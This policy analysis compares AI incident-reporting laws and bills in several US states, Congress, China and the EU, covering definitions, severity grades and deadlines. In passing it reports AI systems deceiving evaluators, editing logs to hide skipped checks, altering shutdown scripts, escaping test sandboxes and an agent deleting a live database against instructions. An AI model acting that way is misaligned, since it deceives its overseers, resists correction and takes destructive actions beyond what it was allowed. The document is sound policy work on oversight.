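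That number covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report, which can include incidents reported only by a member of the public. If the review comes late, an incident from one year may appear in the next year's figures. The total could be zero even in a year with several thefts of model weights and a foiled bioweapon plot.

Another state agency, the Department of Technology, must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review might change which companies must report, but it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report.

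SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's own. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, so Congress may not have to act. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this route declares so to Cal OES, and any breach of the federal standard then also violates California law.

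Cal OES can accept a federal standard that does not require reports to California. Developers could then report only to the federal government, and California's total could fall without any improvement in safety. The state would have to obtain the federal reports some other way to keep its count complete.

### What New York and Illinois change

The current text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a set of amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The official code page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison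 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Both states keep the four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident, its definition of catastrophic risk and its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the answers to the four cases above are the same in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state-level model. Apart from the shorter deadline of 72 hours, the laws differ mainly in who receives the reports and what happens to them.

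| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Reports on smaller models | Encouraged | No provision | Encouraged |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
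| If a federal standard replaces state reporting | No copy to the state required | Copy to the state at the same time | Standard must also require independent audits |

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research. Under New York's rule on copies, its figures would stay complete even if developers switched to a federal standard. The state also gives its regulator direct power to make rules, as Gluck notes, so New York could come to apply the shared wording differently from California.

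Illinois adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) limits these audits to the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must comply with its framework. An auditor might therefore find that the company ignored its procedure for identifying incidents, which could reveal an incident that it failed to report.

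One event could lead to reports in all three states, and a developer in Illinois has to notify two offices. Because each state will anonymise its summary, readers may not be able to tell whether two summaries describe the same incident. Adding the three totals would then overstate the number of incidents.

### What the federal bills would add

Congress has not passed a reporting duty of this kind. As of September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two of the bills before the House would require reports of far more events than the states do, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight even when nobody is hurt.

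The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June. He described it as an early-warning mechanism, as PYMNTS reported. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers pose significant risks, and those developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

- behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
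- theft of weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help people to mount serious cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, without prompting, can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for security;
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented.

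Commerce could add other events by regulation. Under this bill, a model that edits its log to hide skipped checks could be reportable, because the developer would not have to show any increase in catastrophic risk. The exception for tests is also narrower than California's, because it does not apply if the behaviour in the test indicates that the model would do something similar in deployment.

The developer would have to report the theft of weights from the earlier example at once. The same would apply to the bioweapon plot, but only if the police had stopped it. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped the man, the event would not count as a near miss, although the developer might still have to report the model's dangerous capability. The developer would probably not have to report the suicide or the biased hiring tool.

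This list would make early warning more likely but could produce totals that are hard to interpret. Some entries are events, while others are findings about what a model can do. If a model tries to bypass the same restriction in a thousand conversations, the bill does not specify whether the developer should file one report or a thousand. Commerce would have to write rules that avoid duplication as far as practicable. Even then, a company that monitors its models closely would find more attempts than a careless one, and would look worse in the figures.

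The bill tries to make it less risky for developers to report candidly. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Governments could still act on what they learned independently, respond to the danger, or penalise a failure to report. These protections go much further than the assurance in the EU's reporting template, and they make the system better suited to learning from incidents than to holding developers accountable.

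The other bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It keeps the four categories in the states' definition but drops the references to death and bodily injury from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would be reportable.

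The bill does not define loss of control either, which matters more when no injury is required. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a developer tests it. That reading is plausible, but a developer that shut the model down within minutes could argue that it never lost control. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attempt to deceive the developer would still count only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, so the act would catch fewer failed attempts to evade oversight than Moran's bill.

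The July version would also have barred states from passing new laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

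## China's reporting of AI incidents through cybersecurity rules

China's main reporting duty applies to networks, whether or not AI runs on them. It comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They bind companies but create no new substantive obligations, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), because Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already required companies to report incidents. The Measures specify which incidents are serious enough to report, how quickly companies must report them and what the reports must contain.

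### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

Article 12 defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network or information system, or the data and business applications in it, and has an adverse impact on the nation, society or the economy. The event can have almost any cause. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, gives an open-ended list that includes human factors, cyberattacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware defects and force majeure. An AI agent that wipes a database can therefore cause a cybersecurity incident even if no attacker is involved.

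The duty falls on network operators, a very large group. Zhong Lun notes that Chinese law defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to set rules. A chatbot company, a hospital with a triage tool and a bank with a credit-scoring model are probably all network operators, regardless of model size. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that the duty also covers foreign companies that operate networks or provide online services in China.

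A company that hires a contractor to run or secure its systems must still report incidents itself. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* explains that the contractor only has to inform the company and help it report. For example, a contractor that finds that a hospital's triage tool has exposed patient files tells the hospital, which reports the leak to the authorities. But a supplier that runs the tool on its own servers is probably also a network operator that must report, so the authorities could receive two reports of the same leak.

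The public impact requirement excludes many private losses. For example, CMS says companies do not have to report cyber fraud against individuals. If a criminal clones a man's voice with AI and cheats his mother out of her savings, the Measures do not apply.

### Four levels of severity

An operator that discovers an incident must use the guidelines in the annex to the Measures to grade it as particularly major, major, relatively large or general. Operators must report all but general incidents. The table gives the annex's main thresholds. An incident generally reaches a level if it meets any one of the thresholds for that level.

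| What happens | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of essential services or daily life | 100,000 people, or 30% of a city-level region | 1 million people, or 50% of a city-level region | 10 million people, or 50% of a province |
| Leak of personal information | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million (about $700,000) | RMB 20 million ($2.8 million) | RMB 100 million ($14 million) |
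| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical information infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Official or key news websites go down | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Attackers spread unlawful content through a website or platform | 1,000 shares or 10,000 views | 10,000 shares or 100,000 views | 100,000 shares or 1 million views |

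Morgan Lewis's English version of the annex sets the threshold for the major level at 10 million affected people. Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* gives 1 million. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it makes each level's threshold ten times the one below it.

The annex counts water, electricity, gas, oil, heating, transport, medical care and shopping among the services of daily life and sets no minimum duration for a disruption. A faulty AI update that stops 100,000 people from ordering groceries for an hour could therefore be reportable. The threshold of 30 per cent of a region's population rarely matters at this level, because it is lower than 100,000 people only in regions with fewer than about 333,000 people, and most Chinese city-level regions have far more.

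The number of records matters less for some data. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data" and to the more sensitive "core data", mainly to protect national security and the public interest. Mayer Brown reads the annex as automatically placing a leak or theft of important data at the relatively large level or above, and any loss or theft of core data at the major level or above. But the annex also requires the leak to threaten national security and social stability. A company that had trained a model on sensitive power grid records might have to report the theft of a single file, though it could dispute how serious the threat was.

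The numerical thresholds are not exhaustive either. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English version of the Measures, describes the annex as setting criteria through examples. Each reportable level also has a catch-all for other incidents that pose a comparable threat to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest. CAC could use this to require operators to report an AI failure that meets none of the thresholds. But the operator assesses the incident first, as companies do in the EU and California.

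A general incident may still have to be reported under another law. Huld explains that the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify the authorities when personal information has leaked or may leak, so a company that exposes 900,000 people's records must still notify them. Operators of critical information infrastructure must also report significant threats they discover, so the reporting system covers some hazards as well.

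Sector rules can add further duties, and some of them give more weight to individuals. gov.cn's *数据安全事件分级*, a grading scheme for data incidents in banking and insurance, counts a leak or misuse of sensitive data as a relatively large incident if it seriously damages one person's property or reputation. MIIT's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, the industry ministry's emergency plan for data incidents, also includes harm to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Under both, an incident begins with something happening to data, so a credit model that unfairly rejects applicants using data the bank lawfully holds would not obviously qualify.

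Under the Measures, a company that delays, falsifies or conceals a report faces heavier penalties if this has serious consequences, as do the staff responsible. The authorities may reduce or waive penalties for a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. This is more leniency than the EU offers, but it is not immunity, and Huld warns that a report can prompt an investigation into other breaches of data law.

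The reports are hard to use for counting AI incidents because the Measures do not require operators to state whether AI was involved. Operators must describe the affected system, the type and level of the incident, its probable cause and how it is likely to develop, and later send a fuller review of causes and lessons. CAC could search these descriptions for AI failures, but the count would depend on how each operator explained the cause. None of the Measures' 14 articles requires CAC to publish reports or totals.

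### Which AI failures meet the thresholds

Leaks from AI services are the clearest case. Suppose a chatbot company leaves a database unprotected, and someone copies the phone numbers and conversations of a million users. This is a relatively large incident, so the company must report it to CAC's provincial branch within four hours. California would not require the company to report the same leak as a critical safety incident, because the thief took users' records and not the model's weights.

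Both Morgan Lewis and Zhong Lun translate the threshold as the personal information of a million "citizens". A company with customers abroad could therefore argue that a leak falls below the threshold if most of the victims are foreigners, although the catch-all or the threshold for economic loss might still apply.

AI agents can also cause reportable damage. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes, according to the World Internet Conference's expert report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In China, a similar deletion would fit Article 12 as harm to data caused by a software failure, if the effects reached beyond the company. Whether the company had to report it would then depend largely on the financial loss. A direct loss of RMB 5 million would be enough, but a smaller loss could put a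 small firm out of business.

A large failure can also fall below the thresholds when it is split across several companies. Suppose three clinics each run their own copy of an AI assistant, and the same flaw exposes 700,000 patients' records at each. The flaw exposes 2.1 million records in total, but each clinic could grade its own leak as a general incident. If the supplier ran the assistant for all three on its own network, it would probably have to report the combined leak.

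Bad medical advice is much harder to fit into the Measures. Suppose a health chatbot tells patients to stop taking a heart drug, and 40 of them die. The annex has no threshold for deaths or injuries, and the chatbot's network worked normally throughout. A lawyer could argue that defective software harmed a "business application", because the chatbot stopped doing its job. But that reading would make every wrong answer a potential cybersecurity incident, and the annex's specific examples concern outages, leaks, tampering and financial loss. CAC might still demand a report under the catch-all if the deaths caused public alarm. Without such a demand, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

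Discrimination probably falls outside the rules too. A hiring tool that rejects thousands of women because of their sex has not damaged a network or leaked data, so the number of victims would not make the incident reportable.

The same is true of a model that deceives its developer in testing. If the model edits a log to hide what it did, it has arguably harmed data in the developer's system, but an event confined to a laboratory has no obvious impact on the nation, society or the economy. If the model then shut down a service that 100,000 people rely on, the developer would have to report the outage, and the deception would appear in the report only as part of the cause.

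### What the AI-specific instruments add

The clearest reporting duty specific to AI comes from China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which have applied to providers since August 2023. Wei and Heim write that providers must give users a channel for reporting problems and must report illegal content to the government. The measures also require providers to stop generating and spreading such content, remove it, and correct the model, for example through further training.

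This duty covers unlawful content, regardless of how much harm it does. Taken literally, it requires a provider to report a banned political text that only one user has seen, but not fatal medical advice that breaks no law. A count of these reports would mostly measure how often models produced unlawful content and how well providers detected it.

China has since issued binding rules on labelling AI-generated content (2025) and on human-like AI services (April 2026), as well as a policy document on agents (May 2026), all of which the World Internet Conference lists. Each covers a particular kind of product or content, so none creates a general duty to report AI incidents.

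The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI does not require companies to report anything. The article commits the state to supporting research, building infrastructure, developing ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, describes it as a statement of principle that places no direct legal duty on most companies.

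The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's most detailed account of AI risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. The framework is guidance, not law, and TC260 presents it in the preface as a way to build consensus on preventing and managing risks (*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026).

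The framework covers many of the failures that the reporting rules probably miss. It lists bias and hallucination (when a model makes up false information) as risks, along with models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. TC260 also describes reported cases in which models changed shutdown scripts to keep running, or broke out of isolated test environments and entered outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 therefore recognises the kind of deception that can be reportable in California, but the framework does not legally require developers to report it when they find it in their own models.

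The framework grades risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. This differs from grading incidents. A hospital could rate its triage tool as high-risk before anything had gone wrong, then use it for years without an incident.

TC260 opened a consultation in December 2024 on a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft grades incidents on four levels, based on their effects on operations and data, business losses and harm to society. The scale is similar to the one in the Measures, but the guide would not bind AI companies because it is a practice guideline.

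An industry standard that took effect on 1 November 2026, YD/T 7173-2026, grades AI risks as severe, high, medium or low. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song, 2026) lists minor financial or reputational damage to an organisation as a low risk, and the shutdown of its key business or a leak of its critical data as severe risks. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory. The standard could help companies notice problems earlier, but it grades risks and does not replace a legal definition of an incident.

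A World Internet Conference report defines an AI incident in terms close to those of the OECD and the EU. Its definition includes injuries and violations of rights, so the 40 deaths and the biased hiring tool would both be AI incidents. Experts from Chinese universities and companies worked on the report with foreign colleagues, but it is not binding and does not represent any country's position. Chinese companies have a suitable definition to use, but no general duty to report the events it covers.

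### Three ways of grading severity

China mainly grades incidents by the scale of disruption. The EU looks first at what an AI system has harmed, such as health, fundamental rights or property. California, New York and Illinois focus on how close an event comes to a catastrophe. The table applies the three definitions to the same events, whether or not the company involved would have to report them under each law.

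| Event | China's Measures | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot service leaks a million users' records | Yes | Possibly, as a large-scale infringement of rights | No |
| An AI tool misses a blood clot and the patient dies | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A hiring tool rejects thousands of women because of their sex | Probably not | Yes | No |
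| A fault in an AI system cuts power to 200,000 people for two days, with no lasting damage | Yes | No, unless someone dies or suffers another listed harm | No |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Probably not | No | Yes |

The laws measure different things as well as setting different thresholds, so changing the thresholds would not make these lists match. If China required a report for every leaked record, the missed blood clot would still not count. The hiring tool would still be outside the American states' definition of catastrophic risk even if they lowered the threshold from more than 50 casualties to one.

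Where the rules measure the same kind of harm, their thresholds can differ greatly. A direct loss of about $700,000 meets the threshold in China, while the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than $1 billion, over 1,400 times as much. The EU sets no fixed sum for losses, but a single death meets its threshold. China's annex gives no figure for deaths.

The rules probably differ largely because the agencies receiving the reports have different jobs. CAC and the police need to know about attacks and outages in time to contain them. According to Zhong Lun, when CAC issued the Measures, an engineer at China's national cyber emergency centre pointed to increasingly sophisticated attacks and frequent data breaches. A European market surveillance authority has to decide whether a product is safe and respects people's rights. California's reports go to an emergency office under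 a law about catastrophic risk. A discriminatory hiring tool would matter to the European authority, but an emergency office could do little about it.

Each of the three systems mixes different criteria for what must be reported. China's annex gives special weight to political order, so a two-hour outage of a municipal government website can be reportable even if few people tried to visit it. In the EU, the Commission's proposal would make scale a criterion for rights infringements, which would have to be reported only when they are widespread. In the American states, loss of control over a frontier model is reportable if it causes even one minor injury, with no need to show that a catastrophe was near.

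China's system also grades incidents by severity, while the definitions in the EU and the American states only separate reportable events from the rest. If CAC published its figures by level, readers could see whether a rise came from outages that affected 100,000 people or 10 million. They would learn much less about physical harm, because an AI failure that kills 40 people might count as a general incident, or not as a cybersecurity incident at all.

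## Reporting deadlines and when the clock starts

Once an event meets one of these definitions, a company has between one hour and fifteen days to report it, depending on the law and the kind of event. The table gives the deadline for the first report.

| Rule | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
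| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, to Cal OES |
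| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
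| China, the Measures | Reportable incident affecting critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| China, the Measures | Reportable incident at a central government body | 2 hours |
| China, the Measures | Reportable incident at any other network operator | 4 hours |

The only time limits that apply in practice today are California's, China's and, for companies that have signed it, the Code's. Companies that have not signed must report "without undue delay" under Article 55, which sets no number of days.

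The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that reaches this point on day 4 and reports on day 14 is therefore late, even though the fifteen-day limit has not passed. The two-day limit for a widespread infringement applies, roughly, when a breach of laws protecting individuals affects people in several member states. The Code uses the same scale of deadlines for its signatories and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, according to act legal.

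### Conflicting accounts of the Chinese limits

CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* describes a one-hour deadline for every network operator, and a 30-minute deadline for the most critical events. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) describes a four-hour deadline for most operators, but a 30-minute deadline for operators of critical information infrastructure when an incident is major or particularly major.

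Both accounts are wrong about the half hour. CAC explained in a published question-and-answer session that these operators have one hour to report. The authority that protects the infrastructure then has half an hour to pass a major or particularly major incident on to CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. CBL Translations' English version of the Measures gives the same deadlines. Some of the confusion may come from an earlier draft, which would have given ordinary operators only one hour, according to Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*.

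Severity determines whether an operator must report and how fast the authorities pass the report on, but it does not shorten the operator's deadline. A major incident should reach CAC's national office within 90 minutes if it affects critical information infrastructure, within three hours if it happens at a central government body, and within five hours otherwise.

### What starts the clock

Each of these limits starts when the company learns something about the incident, not when the incident happens, so a company that takes eight months to notice a fault can still report it on time. The laws differ in what the company must learn to start the clock, and this can matter more than the length of the limit. A developer with fifteen days from its first suspicion may have to report sooner than one with 72 hours from confirming the cause.

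Article 73's outer time limits start when the provider "becomes aware" of the serious incident. A death is a serious incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it, so a provider that hears of a death without connecting it to its product is arguably not yet aware of one. For a death, the duty to report immediately starts earlier, once the provider suspects a causal link. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a similar rule in the Code for disruptions of infrastructure, where the two days start from awareness, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough.

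Article 73 also refers to the moment when the deployer becomes aware, "where applicable". This probably means a deployer that has taken over the reporting duty because it could not reach the provider. If it meant any deployer, a provider could miss the deadline before hearing of the incident. For example, if a power company noticed permanent damage on Monday and told its software vendor on Thursday, the vendor would already have missed the two-day limit.

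California's fifteen-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. The section does not specify how certain a developer must be before an incident counts as discovered. A developer could argue that it has discovered an incident only once it has confirmed every part of the definition, including that a loss of control caused the injury. A slow investigation could then delay the report for months.

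New York's wording makes it harder to delay reporting until the developer is certain. According to Gluck, the 72 hours start either at a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The earlier of the two must count, because otherwise the second would have no effect. A developer can therefore wait only while its evidence is too weak to support a reasonable belief. This difference between the two states may matter more than the gap between 72 hours and fifteen days.

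The Chinese limits are so short that a small difference in wording can double them. CBL Translations and CMS both describe an operator that becomes aware of an incident, grades it and reports it, which suggests that the four hours include the grading. In Mondaq's account, the four hours start when the operator identifies a qualifying incident. Suppose a company discovers at 9:00 that someone has copied its customer database, and needs until 15:00 to establish that the copy covers more than a million people. The report is due at 13:00 on the first reading and at 19:00 on the second. On the first reading, the deadline passes before the company knows that it has to report, so a cautious company would file anyway and correct the grade later.

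### First reports, updates and final reports

Most of the rules let a company report before it has finished investigating. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report that follows an incomplete one. The Code is stricter and requires signatories to update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

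A Chinese operator that cannot determine the cause or likely course of an incident in time can report the basic facts first. These are the operator's name, the affected system, when and where the incident happened, its type and level, the harm so far and the measures taken. After a ransomware attack, the operator also reports the sum demanded and how and when the attackers wanted it paid. Sources disagree about when the rest is due. CBL Translations gives 24 hours, but Mayer Brown says "promptly", and Yang (2025), in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, reads the Measures the same way. JETRO's figure of 72 hours probably comes from the official reporting form, translated by Yang, which sets that limit from the first report.

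In China, an operator has 30 days after dealing with an incident to submit a review of the causes, the response, the damage, who was responsible and the lessons. The Code allows 60 days. Both periods start when the incident is over, so a company that keeps a case open also postpones its final report. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring updates every four weeks. Chinese operators must report important new developments in the meantime, but on no fixed schedule.

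California requires much less. Amendments are optional there, so Cal OES may never receive a correction if a developer's first account of an incident is wrong.

### A death on day 0

To see how these rules work together, suppose that in 2028 an ambulance service in an EU country uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The software company that sells the system built it on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The model's developer has signed the Code.

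At 10:00 on day 0, a fault causes the software to rank a man with chest pains far too low, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The software company hears of the death that afternoon but sees no connection with its product. At 10:00 on day 3, its staff find strange rankings in the logs, suspect the system and alert the model's developer. At 10:00 on day 20, tests confirm that an error in the model's output delayed the ambulance.

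| Rule | When the first report is due |
|---|---|
| Article 73, for the software company | Immediately on day 3, and by day 13 at the latest |
| Code of Practice, for the model's developer | By day 13 at the latest |
| California, New York and Illinois | No report |
| China, if the same thing happened there | Probably no report |

The confirmation on day 20 comes too late to affect any of these reports. An authority might argue that the software company was aware of the incident from day 0, because it knew of the death, which would bring the outer limit forward to day 10. If the man had survived with serious brain damage, the limit would be fifteen days, or day 18 if counted from day 3. The company would then have slightly more time to investigate, because it could argue that strange rankings in a log created only a suspicion and not yet a reasonable likelihood.

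Later reports depend on when the incident is resolved. If the model's developer sends its first report on day 13 and resolves the incident on day 50, it must send an update by day 41 and a final report by day 110. The software company must send a complete report but has no fixed deadline for it.

The American laws do not apply because a badly ranked call is not a loss of control, and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a frontier model had escaped its developer's control and caused the death, with the same suspicion on day 3 and confirmation on day 20. In California, the report would be due on day 18 if suspicion counts as discovery and on day 35 if it does not. In New York, it would be due at 10:00 on day 6 if the logs supported a reasonable belief, and at 10:00 on day 23 at the latest. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would fall at one of the same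 two times, depending on whether suspicion or confirmation started the clock.

The 24-hour rule in California and New York would apply if the model were still running and likely to kill someone else. If the developer discovered this at 10:00 on day 3, it would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by 10:00 on day 4.

In China, the death alone meets none of the thresholds, though CAC could ask for a report under its catch-all for comparable threats. But suppose the fault had frozen the whole system at 10:00 on day 0, cutting off emergency calls in a city of 2 million people, and the operator noticed five minutes later. The operator would have to report by 11:05 if the system is critical information infrastructure, and by 14:05 otherwise. In the first case, the authority that receives the report must pass it on within half an hour. These deadlines would apply even if no one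 yet knew that an AI system was to blame, and the form would allow the operator 72 more hours to explain the cause.

### Deadlines in twenty middle powers

The August 2026 survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for such rules outside the United States and China, in nineteen countries and the EU. None of these hosts a frontier developer, but each has some influence over how people use the models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statutes, guidance and strategies, and used AI models to help extract the provisions. They recorded a provision as absent only after they had finished searching that jurisdiction, and they sent the results for each jurisdiction to an outside expert.

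The survey counted a provision as incident reporting if it required someone to be notified after a harm on the OECD's list for serious AI incidents. It left out national security and defence, along with duties triggered only by hazards or near misses. A provision also had to be linked to general-purpose AI or its particular risks, which ruled out ordinary cybersecurity laws and would have ruled out China's Measures. The survey is therefore a good guide to the rules governments have written for general-purpose AI, but it understates what a company may have to report after an AI failure.

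Of the 27 operative provisions that the researchers found, some of which only recommend reporting, six set a defined period:

- two guidelines from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, give six hours;
- a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts gives 72 hours;
- Article 73 of the AI Act, and the new Article 75(1a) that applies its schedule to reports sent to the AI Office, give two to fifteen days;
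- the EU's Code of Practice has its own staged schedule.

This amounts to four different schedules from three jurisdictions. The other 21 provisions use words such as "promptly", follow the timing in existing sector rules, leave the period to be decided later, or do not mention timing.

Eight of the 27 provisions send reports through channels that authorities built for other purposes, such as reporting cyber incidents, financial crime or data breaches. Reports sent this way do not always have a fixed deadline. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies, for example, use the existing system for financial incidents but only ask for a report "immediately". Companies should report when a serious incident may occur, so a report can be due before the incident happens.

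The survey calls the periods "not comparable" because few of them are numbers. It would make little sense to rank six hours, "timely" and a limit that a Brazilian regulator has yet to choose. The survey goes too far when it says that a company cannot breach a duty with no stated period, and that whether a deadline exists therefore matters more than how long it is. A company that waited six months to report a fatal incident would have trouble showing that it had reported "without undue delay", and the EU can fine companies that breach Article 55. But an authority would struggle to prove that a report after nine days was late, and two authorities could easily disagree about it.

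Penalties are as rare as deadlines, and a provision with one does not always have the other. Six provisions attach a consequence to a failure to report, but only Article 73, Article 75(1a) and the Brazilian resolution also set a deadline, and the Brazilian consequence is corrective action, not a fine. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Two Indian provisions deliberately separate reporting from penalties. The one in the government's guidelines envisages a national incident database to which people can report without fear of a penalty.

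### Short limits and long limits

A short deadline lets an authority warn others sooner, while a fault is still doing damage. If the ambulance service's system has a fault, every other service that uses the same version is at risk until someone warns it. With a fifteen-day limit, those services could keep using the faulty version for two weeks or more.

The benefit of fast reporting depends on how quickly authorities handle the report. Article 73 gives a market surveillance authority seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. Even if a provider reports permanent damage to a power station on the second day, the authority could wait until the ninth to act and still meet its deadline. China's authorities have an hour or less to pass a major incident upwards, so the time saved by fast reporting is less likely to be lost.

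Short deadlines can lead to false alarms. In the first hours, staff often cannot tell a software fault from a human error or a coincidence, and a company that fears a penalty will report to be safe. China's amended Cybersecurity Law gives companies more reason to do so. JETRO reports fines of up to RMB 10 million for companies and RMB 1 million for responsible staff when a failure to meet security duties, including reporting, has very serious consequences. Yang suggests that cautious companies may want to report even incidents at the lowest level, since the Measures do not explicitly exempt them. JETRO reads the Measures as requiring no report at that level, which seems right, but Yang's advice could still lead to unnecessary reports. If most reports turn out to be unimportant, officials may take longer to notice the serious ones.

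Early reports also lack detail. A report filed after four hours may contain little more than the system's name and the fact that it has stopped. This is enough for a warning but not for finding the cause, though follow-up reports largely solve the problem. A longer deadline does not produce a detailed report unless the law requires one. SB 53 gives California's developers much longer to file the first report but requires only a short statement.

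Reporting can also slow the response itself, which is harder to avoid. The engineers who can describe a fault are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a small company may have only two or three of them. If two of them spend an hour on a form during an outage, the outage may last longer. The Chinese system reduces this burden by accepting reports through a hotline, a website, WeChat, email or fax, and by letting the operator report the cause later. The operator still has to grade the incident first, which can take longer than filling in the form.

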